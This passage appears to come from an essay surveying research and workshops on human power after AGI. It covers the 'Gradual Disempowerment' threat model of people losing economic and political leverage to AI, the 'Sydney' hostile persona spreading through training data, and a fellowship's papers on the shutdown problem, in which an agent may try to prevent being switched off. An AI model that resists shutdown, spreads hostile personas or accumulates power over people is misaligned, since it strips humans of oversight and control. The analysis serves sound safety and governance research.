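4. These systems already reward some things that harm people, and AI will pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
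5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, for example when a company spends its profits on lobbying.
6. If all the systems drift together, people could lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end even to keep themselves alive.

Implicit alignment is the most original idea here. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook it because no society has ever been without it. They apply it to states by looking at what governments have needed from citizens. A government that wanted a productive economy and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that depended on taxes had to keep its taxpayers productive and get most of them to pay voluntarily. A ruler could not treat his soldiers and police, or their families, too badly, because the soldiers and police might refuse orders, overthrow him or stand aside while somebody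 else did.

AI could remove all of these reasons. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages, autonomous weapons could replace soldiers, and a government with good enough surveillance could stop a protest before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to draft them and how to interpret existing ones.

The economic part of the argument starts with the US economy, where consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP and pay for work has stayed near 60 percent for over a century. Companies make coffee because people want it, and people can pay for it because they have jobs. If AI did those jobs, most income would no longer go to workers.

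This need not make people poor. Suppose an economy of 100 units grows to 1,000 while the share people spend on themselves falls from 70 percent to 10 percent. People now consume 100 units instead of 70, but nine tenths of the economy serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

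On culture, they argue that harmful ideas used to be limited because an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them, but that an ideology spreading among AI systems wouldn't have that limit. Their early example is "Sydney", an erratic and sometimes hostile personality in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its conversations online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small, but the behaviour spread partly because machines reproduce it easily.

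Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedy for lost wages, in which the state taxes AI profits and shares them out, only moves the problem. People would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, so leverage would shift from citizens to the state. I find this the most useful part of the paper because it applies to nearly every proposal for a universal basic income.

### How strong the argument is

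Retired people are a difficult case for Kulveit and colleagues' argument. They earn no wages and nobody expects them to fight, yet many democracies treat them rather well, largely because they vote. This suggests that voting alone can protect people more than the argument implies. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to become pensioners, and that every democracy so far has needed at least some of its voters.

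Norway also weakens the evidence from oil states, because it was a settled democracy when it found oil and still is one. If strong institutions can survive when a state gets much of its money from sources other than its citizens, the best response to AI may be to strengthen them beforehand. Kulveit and colleagues recommend making institutions "more robust to human obsolescence", but they don't say how.

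A government that depends on its people is not always kind to them, because a ruler who needs their obedience has a reason to teach them to obey. One of the sources cited on schooling is "Education or Indoctrination?", an article by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. But advanced AI requires chip factories, power stations and fairly stable politics, and a society that had impoverished most of its members might fail to supply them. The process could then stall halfway, which would not be a good outcome but would leave people with some bargaining power.

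Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They suggest measuring the problem, for instance by tracking AI's share of GDP or the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes. They also suggest requiring human oversight, taxing AI revenue and building AI delegates to argue for people's interests. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, since a country that gave up the economic benefits would fall behind countries that didn't.

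### Vancouver, San Diego and Berkeley

The Vancouver workshop, "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria", took place on 14 July 2025 alongside ICML, a large machine-learning conference. An equilibrium here is a state that nobody has enough reason to leave, so it tends to last. David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit organised the workshop (Schaeffer, *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, 2025). The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto supported it. Duvenaud, a professor at Toronto, had recently finished a long sabbatical with Anthropic's alignment researchers (Forethought, *Politics and power post automation*).

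*Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* puts political theory first among the fields the organisers wanted to draw on. But it describes its five questions for discussion as empirical, and none of them is about who ought to rule. One asks whether aligning each AI system with one person would be enough to solve global coordination problems. Another asks whether harsh competition for resources makes it hard to preserve values that don't help anyone compete.

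Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has funded much AI safety research, gave the opening keynote, "Can Goodness Compete?" He asked whether cooperative agents can survive among "locusts", which use everything they have to copy themselves. One hopeful answer is that good agents can adopt any strategy that works for bad ones. According to Schaeffer's notes, Carlsmith thought there were many reasons this might fail. Having values can itself be a disadvantage, since an agent that refuses to break certain rules gives up whatever it could have gained by breaking them.

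The San Diego meeting, on 3 December 2025, overlapped with the NeurIPS conference and was free but by invitation. In *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, Duvenaud, Douglas and colleagues (2025) told applicants to assume that AI will eventually transform society and that people will be able to control or align it, and asked what should come next in economics, culture and governance. The assumption about alignment allowed people who disagreed about technical safety to discuss taxes and elections. Lazar and Pascal had made the same assumption in their essay on AGI and democracy.

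The draft programme included Anton Korinek on the economics of AI and Anna Yelizarova of the Windfall Trust on universal basic income. Deger Turan, who co-wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Kulveit and others, was to speak about concrete ways people could slowly lose control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had written about catastrophic risk for the Knight series, was listed to give a talk titled "Taking post-AGI human power seriously". In her gradual scenario, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. The scenario in "Gradual Disempowerment" doesn't require a shock, because people can lose everything while the economy is growing.

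The Berkeley workshop on 23 and 24 May 2026 reused the title of the Vancouver workshop. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* lists political economy, the role of AI in society, and cultural and moral change as its themes. Under political economy, the organisers asked how political systems can adapt "to a world where humans are no longer necessary". No account of the discussion seems to be public, so the programme is the only evidence of what the meeting was about.

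The announced speakers had very different expectations. Paul Christiano's talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future". Andrew Critch had earlier estimated a 50 percent chance, on top of other dangers, that humanity would gradually hand the Earth to AGI and go extinct as a result. David Krueger, another co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", was to explain how a pause in developing AGI might work.

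### How many speakers studied politics

As with the Knight papers, the count below includes people whose main research is in political science or political philosophy.

| Meeting | Programme | Political scientists and theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver, July 2025 | 13 talks | 1 (Morgan MacInnes) |
| San Diego, December 2025 | 9 talks in the draft programme | 1 (Iason Gabriel) |
| Berkeley, May 2026 | 10 speakers announced, one of them tentative | 0 |

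Political theorists therefore held two of the 32 places, or about 6 percent. The Berkeley figure is the least certain, because the organisers listed no employers and several speakers work on public policy. Gabriel was also the only political theorist on an earlier San Diego list of twelve names.

The Vancouver count comes from the list of talks in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*. The recorded talks total 127 minutes. The two keynotes take up 52 minutes, and the talk by MacInnes, the only speaker from a political science department, takes up 13.

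At least five of the 13 Vancouver talks were about states or public institutions, though researchers from outside political theory gave most of them. Fazl Barez of Oxford asked which AI capabilities help governments and which help citizens. Aviv Ovadya, who had also spoken at IWORD, discussed how democratic institutions could cope with pressure from AI. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute argued for aligning institutions together with AI.

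### Whether competition makes states treat people worse

The best exchange on record is between MacInnes and Liam Patell, who spoke immediately after him and disagreed. MacInnes presented joint work with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who founded GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. Patell works at GovAI. According to GovAI's page *Liam Patell*, he trained in philosophy at Oxford and was previously a fellow with the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. Their disagreement was real, but they came from the same small part of the AI field.

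According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes with other societies. On this view, competition selects some institutions over others over time, much as natural selection favours some animals. If competition is fierce enough, even a harmless-looking technology can make people worse off, because it may give an advantage to societies that treat their members badly.

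Suppose a country has good schools and high wages because its arms industry needs skilled workers. If a machine replaces those workers, a rival can cut schools and wages and spend the money on weapons. The first country then has to do the same or risk defeat, even if nobody in its government wants to. MacInnes and colleagues made a similar argument in a 2024 article, "Anarchy as Architect". Kulveit and colleagues quote its conclusion that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

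Schaeffer wrote that he couldn't tell whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises do sound like platitudes, since few people would deny that institutions affect both welfare and military strength. But the conclusion also requires the new technology to favour *harsh* institutions and losing states to disappear or copy the winners, and either condition could fail. Rivalry can also reward better treatment of citizens. Historians such as Mary Dudziak have argued that Cold War competition helped the American civil rights movement because segregation embarrassed the United States abroad.

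The same point explains how MacInnes's argument fits with "Gradual Disempowerment". Kulveit and colleagues say that competition once gave states a reason to educate people, while MacInnes says it can give them a reason to neglect people. Both can be right, because a state that looks after its people tends to win while they are productive, but that advantage shrinks or disappears once machines are more productive.

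Patell replied with evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread when their success depends on what others do. It began in biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) explains that the "evolution" can be cultural. Among states, it could mean governments copying institutions that have worked elsewhere. Patell argued that under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete, there is an equilibrium in which both keep treating their citizens well.

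His talk lasted six minutes, and he lists the paper, "Cooperation as Bulwark", as work in progress. The public summaries give his conclusion but not his equations. The payoffs below are therefore invented to illustrate how the two conclusions can differ, and neither MacInnes nor Patell used them. The numbers represent the strength of each government, not the welfare of its people.

| | B protects its citizens | B squeezes its citizens |
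|---|---|---|
| **A protects its citizens** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A squeezes its citizens** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If the governments choose only once, each does better by squeezing its citizens, whatever the other does. A gets 5 instead of 3 if B protects its citizens, and 1 instead of 0 if B squeezes them. MacInnes concludes that both governments end up with 1, although both would have been stronger at 3, and that their citizens suffer too.

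Now suppose the two governments choose again every decade, and each protects its citizens until the other stops. Let each decade count for a fraction *d* of the one before. A government that always protects its citizens gets a total of 3/(1 − *d*). One that starts squeezing them gets 5 in the first decade and 1 in every later decade, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Protection yields at least as much as squeezing if *d* is at least one half. At *d* = 0.8, protection yields 15 and squeezing yields 9, while at *d* = 0.3 the totals are about 4.3 and 5.4.

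So the same payoffs can support either conclusion, depending on whether a government expects its rival to respond and whether it cares enough about the decades after that.

The more states an arrangement like this includes, the more places it can break down. Suppose each government has a 5 percent chance per decade of turning on its citizens for reasons of its own, such as a coup, and that one such government is enough to make all the others do the same. The arrangement then has about a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade with two states, and about a 60 percent chance with ten.

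Historical research gives Patell some indirect support. *Technological Change and the International System* covers two hundred years and reports that countries adopt new technology faster when power is spread among more states, because they fear attack or coercion. Pressure to keep up may therefore be weaker when two states dominate. But the study measured the speed of adoption, and a government that adopts a technology slowly can still use it against its own people.

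Patell's result also has two weaknesses. In the illustration, mutual squeezing is also an equilibrium, since a government that stopped on its own would fall from 1 to 0. Two states that start out treating people well may continue to do so, but nothing moves two states that start out squeezing people to the better equilibrium. The threat of retaliation also depends on there being another round. If the first government to replace its workers and soldiers with AI gained a permanent lead, its rival would have no chance to respond. I think the factual question of whether AI would give anyone such a lead matters more to this dispute than the number of states.

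### What participants thought of the meetings

After the Vancouver workshop, Duvenaud said that no one had yet proposed an especially plausible trajectory "in which human interests are respected post-AGI". The best plan available, he said, was to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". He had hoped the workshop would show people that there was no plan, but he worried that it would instead make experts look like they were calmly handling things. He also wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise predictions, even implausible ones.

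Hoping that property rights hold is a political strategy, and it may not be a good one. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who later spoke in San Diego, on the English landed aristocracy, which owned most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. People who own shares in AI companies might likewise find that their ownership loses its value, or that a government no longer has any reason to enforce their property rights.

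Douglas was a little more cheerful after San Diego. He wrote that nobody had good answers, but people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the problem. He described a productive tension between participants who thought alignment was easy and wanted to solve everything else, and those who thought it was hard and hoped that discussing life after AGI would persuade people to stop building it. He called the two groups "strange bedfellows". The organisers assumed that AI will be controllable, which suited the first group. The second group could accept this for the sake of argument, since a bad future with aligned AI is also a reason to stop building AGI.

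Douglas also relayed Yelizarova's point that a proper global basic income would be extremely expensive. At $10 a day for about 8.2 billion people, it would cost roughly $30 trillion a year, or more than a quarter of current world output. One reader replied that AI would create so much wealth that even a small share of it would be enough. Douglas accepted that growth could pay for it, but thought the transition would be fragile. A scheme set up early would have to survive enormous economic change, but if governments wait, the people who need it may no longer have the leverage to demand it.

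Another attendee at San Diego thought there had been fairly little specific, technical discussion of the economics and politics of a world after AGI, and said this was mainly because it was nobody's job to think about such questions. That is only partly true, since many political scientists spend their careers studying why rulers share power and why democracies collapse. A programme with one political theorist among nine speakers was unlikely to make much use of what they know.

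### Political science without much democratic theory

Political scientists made an important contribution to this series, mostly through their writing. Kulveit and colleagues draw on Charles Tilly for the link between a state's needs and its citizens' rights, on Margaret Levi for the importance of voluntary compliance, and on research about "rentier states" for the danger of rulers living on oil revenue. Without this work, their section on states would have little historical evidence. They also cited MacInnes's article six months before he spoke in Vancouver, so the workshop did not introduce them to his argument.

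Two of the Berkeley speakers had used political science in a similar way. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, governments, and free societies*, start from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. They argue that AGI could push a country out on either side, because a government could use surveillance to become despotic or private groups with AGI could make it irrelevant. Kulveit and colleagues concentrate on states that become too powerful. The danger of a weak state adds to their account and complicates their remedies, because a rule that weakens the state might protect people from one danger while exposing them to the other.

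These are all theories about what makes governments behave well or badly. Kulveit and colleagues leave out legitimacy, saying in a footnote that they don't intend to argue about whether current systems are ethical or just. Elsewhere they doubt that direct democracy would satisfy citizens' preferences better in the long run, because it could leave the state more exposed to harmful cultural change. They may be right, but they treat democracy only as a means of satisfying preferences.

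The omission affects how one judges relative disempowerment. A population might stay rich and healthy for centuries under governments it can't influence. Kulveit and colleagues would call this an enormous loss of human potential, since people could no longer direct resources to the ends they chose. A democratic theorist would add that nobody had the right to rule them in that way. Researchers looking for stable equilibria that respect human interests could end up recommending such a society.

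Equality did come up in Vancouver. Richard Ngo, who gave the other keynote, expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and suggested the relationship between parents and children as a model for living together. According to Schaeffer, who missed the talk but recorded part of the discussion, Ngo said that an earlier version of his idea had been an aristocracy in which only the wishes of the more capable agents counted, and that much work remained to combine it with modern egalitarianism.

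A political theorist in the room would probably have mentioned that this comparison has a long history. In the seventeenth century, Robert Filmer defended the power of kings by comparing it to a father's. John Locke answered that parents have authority over children only until they grow up and can reason for themselves. If AI systems took the parents' place, the gap in ability would not close, so people would never grow up in the relevant sense. Locke accepted parental authority because it ends, so Ngo's model would need some other justification.

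Contestation, people's ability to challenge those who hold power over them, received more attention. Barez warned about AI systems that act too fast for democratic oversight and give no explanation that anyone could dispute. Much of Kulveit and colleagues' discussion of the security forces concerns the loss of protest and revolution as a last resort. But they value protest mainly because it keeps governments responsive, so a government that was reliably responsive without it would satisfy them. Gabriel's talk on resisting disempowerment was probably the San Diego talk closest to democratic theory. Gabriel had raised the question of consent at IWORD two years earlier.

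## Workshops on designing institutions for powerful AI, Paris and Seoul, 2026

After the Vancouver workshop, Duvenaud complained that nobody had proposed a plausible way for human interests to survive the arrival of AGI. The organisers of two workshops in 2026 asked participants to help design one. The Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit that tries to build AI systems and markets around people's values, held a workshop in Paris in February. The Cooperative AI Foundation and the Foresight Institute, two nonprofits that support research on new technology, held another in Seoul in July. In May, the political scientist Andy Hall opened a meeting on similar questions at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

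### How an aligned system can serve people badly

The Paris workshop was the Institute's second. The first, held with Oxford's HAI Lab in March 2025, led to *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025), a paper with 32 authors, at least ten of whom also took part in IWORD, the Knight series or the Vancouver workshop. The paper argues that researchers should align AI systems and the institutions around them at the same time. An aligned system pursues the goals of its operator, usually a company or government agency whose own goals depend on what investors, rivals or voters reward. If those goals are bad for people, a better-aligned system will do more damage.

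Their main example is a platform that recommends posts. A user wants close friendships, but the recommendation system receives only a record of what holds her attention. Managers track daily users, and investors track quarterly revenue. Everyone may be doing their job well while the user still spends her evenings scrolling. The Effective Altruism Forum post *reverse alignment* attributes a similar argument to Glen Weyl and others, who thought aligned AI combined with the wrong institutions would probably make things worse.

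Kulveit and colleagues had attributed such failures to people's loss of leverage. Edelman and colleagues put much of the blame on how designers record what people want. A list of someone's choices doesn't show which ones reflect values and which reflect addiction. A written principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what to do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would also record why people care about something and how it relates to their other values.

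The Institute had already tried a version of this with OpenAI's support. A chatbot interviewed about 500 Americans about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some people began with an instruction, such as telling her not to do it because of what the Bible says. When the chatbot asked what mattered to them, they mentioned things such as giving her a chance to talk to more experienced mentors. Participants then judged whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another, and an algorithm combined these judgements to find the values the group considered wisest. According to Edelman and colleagues, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

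The figure is high for such a divisive subject, but it measures only descriptive legitimacy. The method also filters out slogans. Edelman and colleagues give "Abolish the Police" and "Family Values" as examples of statements that may express loyalty to a group instead of a personal value. Farrell and Han would probably object, since people often use slogans to find allies and organise. Someone who wants to abolish the police may mean exactly that, and a process that turns her demand into a concern for community safety would then replace it with a different one.

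A more basic problem is that the platform's managers may already know that its users would prefer friendship to scrolling. If scrolling earns more, a more accurate model of the users' values won't change what the company does, and could help it manipulate them. Edelman and colleagues partly recognise this, because two of their proposals would change what companies earn. One is a higher tax on business that harms people. The other is a new kind of buyer, which is also a good example of what the Paris workshop was trying to design.

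### The Paris workshop and the Institutions Grid

The Institute brought 25 researchers together for a day alongside the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Their fields included political philosophy, law, climate policy and mechanism design, the study of how to write rules that give people good incentives. The organisers wanted to find out how far these fields agreed about which institutions people will need after AGI and how to tell whether a design has succeeded (Klingefjord, 2026, *AGI Institutions Grid*).

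The MINT Lab lists itself as a co-organiser and describes the subject as redesigning democratic institutions so that they stay effective. Klingefjord's summary doesn't mention the lab's role or describe the institutions as democratic. The difference over democracy may only be one of wording, but a design for a market or for negotiations between AI agents could meet most technical criteria without being democratic.

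After the workshop, the Institute produced the AGI Institutions Grid, a chart of the designs it thinks the world needs. The rows are scales of interaction, from two parties up to the whole world. The columns are the functions of an institution, such as setting protocols, learning preferences, protecting rights and providing incentives. Each cell is for designs that serve one function at one scale.

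The "market intermediary" that Edelman and colleagues propose could go in the cell for incentives at the scale of several thousand consumers (an invented figure). It would negotiate on behalf of many customers and pay a company according to how much the customers benefit, by their own standards.

Suppose 10,000 people each pay $20 a month for an AI companion, so the company earns $200,000 whether or not they benefit. The company could earn another $30,000 from advertising by making the companion more compulsive, but the share of users whose lives improve would fall from 75 to 50 percent. With ordinary subscriptions, the company gains by doing this. An intermediary could instead pay the company $8 per user, plus $16 for each user whose life improves.

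| | 75% of users benefit | 50% benefit, with extra advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | $200,000 | $230,000 |
| Payment by results | $200,000 | $190,000 |

The company now does better by leaving the companion as it is. But this works only if the payments are large enough, since $50,000 of extra advertising would make the compulsive version profitable again. It also depends on how benefit is measured. If the intermediary asks users about their mood and friendships but not their sleep, the company can profit by keeping them up at night, which is the problem with proxies that Hadfield-Menell described at Stanford. A companion could also persuade its users to say they are happy. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the open problems. In August 2025, the Meaning Alignment Institute was looking for people to test a social app as part of its research on intermediaries.

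The Meaning Alignment Institute also plans a publication that would pair each proposal with a reply from another researcher. In *Pax Machina*, an appeal on a crowdfunding site, the Institute's founders asked for $65,000 for the first year and budgeted $30,000 to commission work from outside their network. They said the most likely failure was ending up with separate essays instead of a debate. Bengio's essay and Allen and Weyl's essay in the *Journal of Democracy* stayed separate in this way, so paying for replies is a sensible precaution. The appeal is not evidence that anyone has written a reply. The founders also say that the Paris workshop "was reported" as the most influential part of the conference week, but not who reported it.

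Safety researchers elsewhere have also heard the argument. Ryan Lowe, a founder of the Institute, helped lead alignment work on GPT-4 at OpenAI. According to *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), he told more than 200 people in March 2026 that alignment requires both aligned individual systems and institutions for societies of people and AI systems.

### Seoul and the evidence from Team Mirai

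The Seoul workshop took place on 5 July 2026, alongside the ICML conference. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sponsored it. The organisers set out three themes in the Foresight Institute's *Supercooperation*: AI tools for deliberation, concentration of power, and what works in real democracies. They invited about 50 people and gave practitioners much more of the programme than the post-AGI workshops had. The eight speakers included members of a Japanese political movement and a Korean cooperative, but no university political theorists.

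Much of the practical evidence came from Team Mirai, a party that the engineer and novelist Takahiro Anno founded in Japan in 2025. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *‘Supercooperation’* (2026) explains how the party gathers proposals from citizens. A citizen describes a problem to a chatbot, which asks questions and drafts a policy proposal. The party receives the chatbot's summary only if the citizen confirms it is accurate. If enough other citizens support the idea, it becomes an official proposal, which the party's legislators may submit to parliament. The party won one seat in the upper house in July 2025 and eleven in the lower house the following February, with almost 7 percent of the vote.

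These results show that a party can use such a system and attract voters, but not that the system can handle serious conflict, because many of the party's bills are small and uncontroversial, such as one to extend HPV vaccination to men. The foundation says the party turns conversations into law but gives no example of a bill that passed. With eleven seats in the lower house, the party needs other parties' votes to pass one.

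Team Mirai takes no position on divisive questions. It holds a direct vote and acts only if there is consensus. This favours existing law, even though it sounds neutral. If 60 percent of its supporters want to change a law and 40 percent don't, the party does nothing and the 40 percent get what they want. A larger party would find this hard to sustain, since a government has to pass a budget even when people disagree about it.

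Other projects gave AI a smaller role. Euiyoung Kim of Seoul National University ran a climate policy assembly of 50 randomly chosen residents, and his team built a website where other residents could send in opinions. AI helped them express their views clearly and summarised the results for the assembly. Participants generally agreed that AI is most useful in this supporting role. Some thought it would help citizens' assemblies more by improving how members listen and reflect than by including more people.

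Joseph Low and Oscar Duys presented Habermolt, their system for delegating deliberation to AI agents. Users can read and correct what their agents say. The campaigning website Change.org has hired Low and Duys, but probably not as a result of the workshop, since the programme already lists Change.org as their employer.

The day ended with 57 participants voting on 33 statements using Polis, the website from the Anthropic experiment. They cast 1,165 votes, or about 20 each, so many of them didn't vote on every statement. Although many participants build AI tools for cooperation, the most widely shared view was that most current tools of this kind will fail once they face real political incentives. Participants most strongly rejected a prediction that by 2036 people will be better off leaving decisions to AI agents because people don't know what they want.

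In an interview at the workshop, Duvenaud gave competition between governments as a reason for pessimism, as MacInnes had in Vancouver, and put the chance of things going well at about one in five. His interviewer objected that every prediction like Malthus's had been wrong, since synthetic fertiliser allowed food production to keep up with the population. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because many economic historians think Malthus described life before industrialisation fairly well, and it took new technology to prove him wrong about the future. Duvenaud worries that the new technology will itself make people less necessary.

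The organisers designed the day to produce "concrete collaborations", but neither host names a project that began there. They closed by inviting people who needed contacts or funding to get in touch.

### Who set the questions

The Hoover Institution (2026) called its invitation-only meeting of 1 May "Designing Liberty in an Algorithmic Age". Hall, who runs the Free Systems Lab at Stanford, told participants that AI was changing faster than universities and governments could respond, and that they needed new kinds of research and experiments in governance.

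| | Paris | Hoover Institution | Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who framed the questions | A nonprofit led partly by a former OpenAI alignment researcher, with a political philosopher's lab | A political scientist | Two technology nonprofits |
| Main question | Which institutions will people need after AGI? | How can societies govern powerful AI and remain free? | How can AI strengthen democratic decisions? |
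| Place of power in the discussion | Not stated in the public summary | Subject of the opening panel | One of three themes |

Hall's meeting began with the questions of who controls advanced AI and how to constrain them. The Seoul organisers also put power on the programme, but mostly as a danger that builders should prepare their tools to withstand. Builders can do this by making their tools harder to manipulate, without considering whether anyone should limit the companies whose models those tools use.

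A political scientist led the Hoover event, but that didn't guarantee that the people affected would be heard. The speakers on the opening panel came from leading technology organisations and debated what democratic oversight of a few AI companies might be necessary, so some of them may have been discussing limits on their own employers. Much of the afternoon was about forecasting and the future of universities. One presentation covered ways to test whether advanced AI systems could centralise political power, a question political scientists and safety researchers could usefully study together.

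### Who may adopt a design, and who may change it

A democratic theorist would ask who has the authority to put these designs into effect. The organisers' methods mostly leave this question until late. In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *Five Levels for Full Stack Alignment*, research goes from a technique to a working prototype, then to "legitimating tests and proofs", and finally to a paper urging governments to act. According to the Future of Life Institute, judges in an earlier institution-design competition, run with the Foresight Institute, considered how well each proposal would work, how realistic it was and how much good it would do. A proposal could do well on all three even if nobody had the right to impose it.

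The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for inferring that people are entitled to rule because they know best. A test can show that an intermediary makes people happier, but that doesn't entitle its designers to make everyone use it.

Designers can still make proposals. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 were told to revise the existing agreement between the American states, but instead they wrote a new constitution in secret. They had no authority to adopt it, so they sent it to elected conventions in the states, and they included a procedure for amending it. Most of the population couldn't vote for those conventions, which is a reason to care who ratifies. But the Institute could copy the separation between drafting and adopting.

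Edelman and colleagues imagine a company whose fast-acting AI obtains permits for a construction project that will displace many people before they can respond. They suggest that the residents could have AI representatives, trained on a model of their values, to negotiate limits immediately. They criticise earlier proposals for AI systems that guess what voters would approve, saying such systems lack accountability. Their own representatives would also guess, but from a richer description of what people care about and with reasons that others could check. They leave open how such agents could "maintain democratic legitimacy" at speeds that rule out human oversight.

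One partial answer would be to let the AI representatives delay a project but not approve it. The company loses time and money if they wrongly stop construction for 60 days, but people lose their homes if they wrongly agree to it. The residents or their elected council could use the 60 days to decide. This wouldn't work in an emergency where waiting is more dangerous, so somebody would also need authority to make exceptions.

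Seoul participants came closest to these questions when they discussed a project in which an AI moderator had interviewed 81,000 people. Some warned that the moderator has real power over the result, because it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers. The workshop's rules barred attributing remarks to speakers, so readers cannot tell whether the warning came from a safety researcher or someone who works in democratic politics. Participants also discussed surveys suggesting that people trust AI more than their political and religious leaders but don't trust AI companies. Those companies decide how most models behave, so people who rely on an AI adviser may be giving influence to a company they distrust. For Paris, Klingefjord mentions only "harder underlying questions" that any serious proposal will have to face.

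The right to change a design matters as much as the right to adopt it. Habermolt's users can correct their own agents, but this gives them no say in how the agents deliberate. Team Mirai chooses its own threshold for consensus, but its voters can remove its legislators at the next election. An intermediary with 10,000 customers could let them elect its board and vote on how it measures their well-being, as a cooperative might. The largest scale on the Grid has no such membership, and no electorate that could ratify or amend rules for the whole world.

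## Fellowships that brought philosophers into AI safety

The Paris and Seoul workshops each lasted a day, long enough to compare ideas but not to learn a new field. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does technical research and tries to recruit people to the field, had already run a longer program in 2023, when it paid a group of philosophers to work on AI safety full-time for seven months. The philosophers wrote a lot, and much of it appeared in good journals, but hardly any of it was about power among people.

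### What the Center paid for

The Center for AI Safety says on its *About Us* page that it recruited philosophers because the field's concepts were still "nebulous, imprecise, and ill-defined". For example, researchers might say that a model "represents" a fact without agreeing on what would make this true. One fellow, Jacqueline Harding, wrote a paper on that question.

The Center for AI Safety's job advertisement *Research Fellow* offered eight places in San Francisco from January to August 2023. Fellows needed a doctorate in philosophy, finished or in progress, but no experience with AI. Each would receive a $60,000 grant and $20,000 for housing.

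Open Philanthropy recommended a $1,433,000 grant to support the fellowship. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the grant to February 2023. The money also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness (how well models withstand inputs designed to fool them) and for competition prizes at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. Grants and housing would have cost $640,000 for eight fellows, or $1.2 million for 15, the maximum community size mentioned in the advertisement. The grant total is therefore a poor guide to how much went to philosophy.

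The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* credits the fellows with eighteen original papers, a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* and $50,000 in funding for a workshop connecting technical and conceptual researchers. These are the Center's own claims, but the special issue is easy to confirm in outline. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a fellow from Rutgers University–Newark, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, invited submissions in June 2023, and issue 182(7), from 2025, appears to be the result. It includes the paper in which Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad definition of AI safety.

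### What the fellows wrote about

The Center's news page gives the titles of 13 of the papers. They divide as follows, judging mainly by their titles.

| Main subject | Papers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI systems that people can correct or switch off | "The Shutdown Problem", "Shutdown-Seeking AI", "Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI" | 3 |
| Which rules or structure an AI system should have | "Absolutist AI", "Is Deontological AI Safe?", "Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe" | 3 |
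| How AI systems behave or will tend to behave | "Instrumental Convergence?", "There Are No Coherence Theorems", "AI Deception" | 3 |
| What goes on inside a model | "Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing" | 1 |
| Using AI in research and medicine | "AI Language Models Cannot Replace Human Research Participants", "Predicting and Preferring" | 2 |
| Power among AI systems | "The Polarity Problem" | 1 |
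| Power among people or institutions | None | 0 |

Ten of the 13 titled papers are about the design and conduct of AI systems. Even if the five untitled papers were all about power among people, which is unlikely, they would make up less than a third of the 18. The fellows did write about policy for newspapers and magazines, but they kept this mostly separate from their academic work. Nathaniel Sharadin, for instance, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that most AI research shouldn't be public.

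Elliott Thornley's paper is a good example of what the fellowship did well. Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. An agent that prefers a long future, in which it stays on, to a short one, in which it is switched off, may try to prevent the pressing. An agent with the opposite preference may try to cause it. An agent with complete preferences will be neutral only if it values the two futures exactly equally, so any small improvement to either would give it a preference. Thornley calls this more of an engineering problem than a philosophical one, but decision theorists had studied incomplete preferences for decades, and their work could be applied to it.

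### One superintelligence or several

*The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Simon Goldstein, who was then at the Australian Catholic University, came closest to politics. They ask whether people would be safer with one dominant AI system or several, assuming that somebody builds at least one AGI. They use "AGI" to mean a system that plans strategically and seeks power, as well as having general intelligence.

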